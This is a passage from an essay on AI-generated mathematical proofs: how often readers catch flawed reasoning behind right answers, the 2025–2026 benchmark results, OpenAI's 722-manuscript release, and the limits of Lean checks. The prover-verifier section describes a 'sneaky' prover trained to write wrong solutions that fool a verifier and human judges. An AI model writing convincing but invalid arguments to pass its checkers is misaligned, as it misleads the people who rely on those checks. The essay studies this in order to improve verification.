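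Bad reasoning does no harm to a reader who needs only the number and can confirm it, but it matters when people will use the argument itself. A proof has no separate answer to confirm. A doctor may diagnose one illness correctly but rule out a second for a bad reason, and the next doctor may skip a test after reading the notes. A lawyer may correctly advise that a contract is void but give the wrong reason, and the client may then apply that reason to the next contract. In all three cases, a reader who confirms the conclusion is still in the first column of the table and doesn't know whether the argument is sound.

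### How many errors readers catch

Expert graders with enough time probably catch most errors in competition proofs. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' graders marked the same proof, they disagreed 9.6% of the time, mostly because one had overlooked an error. If half of those proofs were invalid, every disagreement came from an oversight, and the graders' oversights were independent, then each grader missed about 11% of the invalid proofs. The true figure could be higher, because both graders tend to miss errors that are hard to see, and then they agree.

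Research-level proofs are harder to check, as the mathematician Daniel Litt describes in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. A model may cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. The text sounds equally confident throughout, so the reader gets no hint about where to look.

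### Training solutions to be easier to check

If fluent text can lower the catch rate, training might also raise it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions more legible, meaning clear and easy to check. They trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. Training ran in rounds, so each new verifier had to handle the latest deceptive solutions.

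They then gave solutions to people who had limited time to judge them. As training went on, these people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. So the effects of training against a small verifier carry over to human readers, whether the prover is helpful or sneaky. Training a model to be convincing makes its text easier to check only if the model is also rewarded for being correct.

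The effect of legibility training on flawed positives depends on how "correct" is defined. If an answer key decides it, a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step and convinces the verifier counts as a success for the helpful prover. Training could then make flawed positives harder to spot. Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge whether solutions were correct, not to find bad steps behind right answers. A version of the prover-verifier game for proofs would need a sneaky prover that writes invalid arguments for true statements.

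### Proof scores since 2025

Early in 2025, models that did well on final answers still wrote poor proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs, and found substantial limitations. A month later, *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025) reported that models fell well short on olympiad problems and often failed to tell correct reasoning from clearly flawed solutions.

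The best results improved within months. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. Three former IMO winners graded its proofs, though OpenAI ran the test itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* followed with its near-perfect Putnam score. Most models remained behind. In November, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-level tests that grade short answers and full proofs separately, and concluded that for most models a correct short answer did not necessarily mean correct reasoning.

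By the end of 2025, the strongest systems were nearly as good at proving results as at finding answers on competition problems, at least when developers used a lot of computation on each problem. Research problems are a harder test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten problems from their own research with unpublished solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that two held up under expert review. Assuming one proof per problem, a reader who caught half of the invalid proofs would have accepted six proofs, four of them invalid.

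OpenAI entered a newer internal model. After consulting experts, OpenAI considered five or six of the model's ten proofs likely to be correct, but other mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of those. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

Later in 2026, models were reaching conclusions that held up better than their proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses leading language models to referee papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The arguments needed repair but the main conclusions survived revision, so the first versions were the research equivalent of flawed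 positives. Eleven papers are too few to give a general rate, and the results can't be compared directly with the competition scores. But they suggest that the gap between correct conclusions and sound reasoning has moved to harder problems, where fewer people can detect it.

### The 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to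 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The first withdrawals came a day after publication. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's November article credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

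Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure counts only what people had found by then, so it isn't an error rate. Outside experts check manuscripts much more slowly than the model produces them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven of them notable. Only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the part of the release without Lean proofs.

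Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how far a reader can trust the successes. Suppose the model really solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's checks wrongly passed 2% of the other 3,700. The release would contain 74 flawed results out of 374, or 20%. If 42% of the 374 had sound Lean proofs, the flawed results would make up about a third of the rest. Had OpenAI tried only 400 problems and solved the same 300, the same checks would have passed two flawed results. Only the 4,000 and the 42% are real figures, but the example shows why a low error rate in checking can still leave many errors in a release selected from thousands of attempts.

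Some of the manuscripts are hard to check because experts cannot follow them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In the formula above, his catch rate is near zero, so reading the solution leaves him about as uncertain as before.

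An unchecked proof can still be useful. One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the manuscript had removed technical difficulties from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary. At the end of November the proof was still unchecked, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. Anything he builds on it therefore depends on the proof being right.

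OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee decides, readers have no argument to examine and can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record.

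### Checks short of a formal proof

Readers who can't follow every line of a solution can still check it in other ways, such as by comparing its final answer with a trusted one. A match confirms the answer, but the reasoning remains as doubtful as that model's reasoning usually is on problems of that difficulty.

When no trusted answer exists, a second derivation can take its place if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two derivations are each right 60% of the time. On an AIME problem, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 999 values, two matching answers are right more than 99.9% of the time. On a question with four options, the figure is 87%, because unrelated mistakes coincide more often. Two samples from one model are a weaker check because their mistakes are related. In Yang's tests, a trained model gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts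 at one problem. A matching answer also doesn't show that the first derivation is valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid method, even though dividing both numbers by 16 confirms its answer of 1/4.

Changing the problem tests the method, provided the suspected shortcut fails on the new version. A model that simplifies fractions by crossing out a shared digit will get 36/64 wrong but 26/65 right, since 26/65 is one of the few fractions where the trick works. If a problem asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b, a model that only tries a = b = 1 correctly gets 2. When the left side becomes a + 4b, the same approach gives 5, but the right answer is 4, at a = 4 and b = 1. A model that solves several such variants probably has a method that works in general, though its written solution to the original problem may still leave out the proof.

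Only a step-by-step review checks the written argument directly, and its value depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Automatic reviewers have become useful for this. *KAPPA* (2026) combines language models with Lean to check proofs in published statistics papers. In a test on three papers with known errors, it found each error at the step named in the published correction and raised no false alarms. One error made a theorem false, and the other two were gaps in the proofs of true theorems. The third paper was a weaker test because the researchers had already seen the correction when they chose which results to check.

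A reviewer can also object to a valid proof. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge model reported 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. The other three came from comparing the AI proofs with human ones that also covered a case about cubes. The propositions concerned only squares, so the AI proofs were complete without the cube case.

Several reviews that find no errors are weaker evidence than they seem if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript on a conjecture from 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version a total of three times and raised no objections, but OSVerify found a second error that made the proof fail. If each of the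 three reviews had an independent 50% chance of catching that error, all three would miss it one time in eight. The chance that all three miss it is probably higher when the reviewers come from the same developer as the model that wrote the proof.

### What a Lean proof covers

A formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the formal statement, but even careful people make mistakes when writing that statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems, which people translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

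A written proof can be wrong even when the Lean proof beside it is valid and proves the right statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. It uses the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the written argument was correct.

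They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced this result in September 2026 with a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version requires m + 5, so it is a weaker result, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code give different bounds on a quantity involving pressure and use different arguments to prove them.

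Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. That result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean code.

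Authors can make that comparison easier by stating how the two are related. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) states that its Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and departs from it at others, and so does not check the written argument. A reader then knows that the theorem is reliable but the written steps still need review. Anyone reusing the lemma from OpenAI's paper needs the same caution, because the Lean code supports the version with m + 5 derivatives, while the version with m + 4 depends on the written proof.
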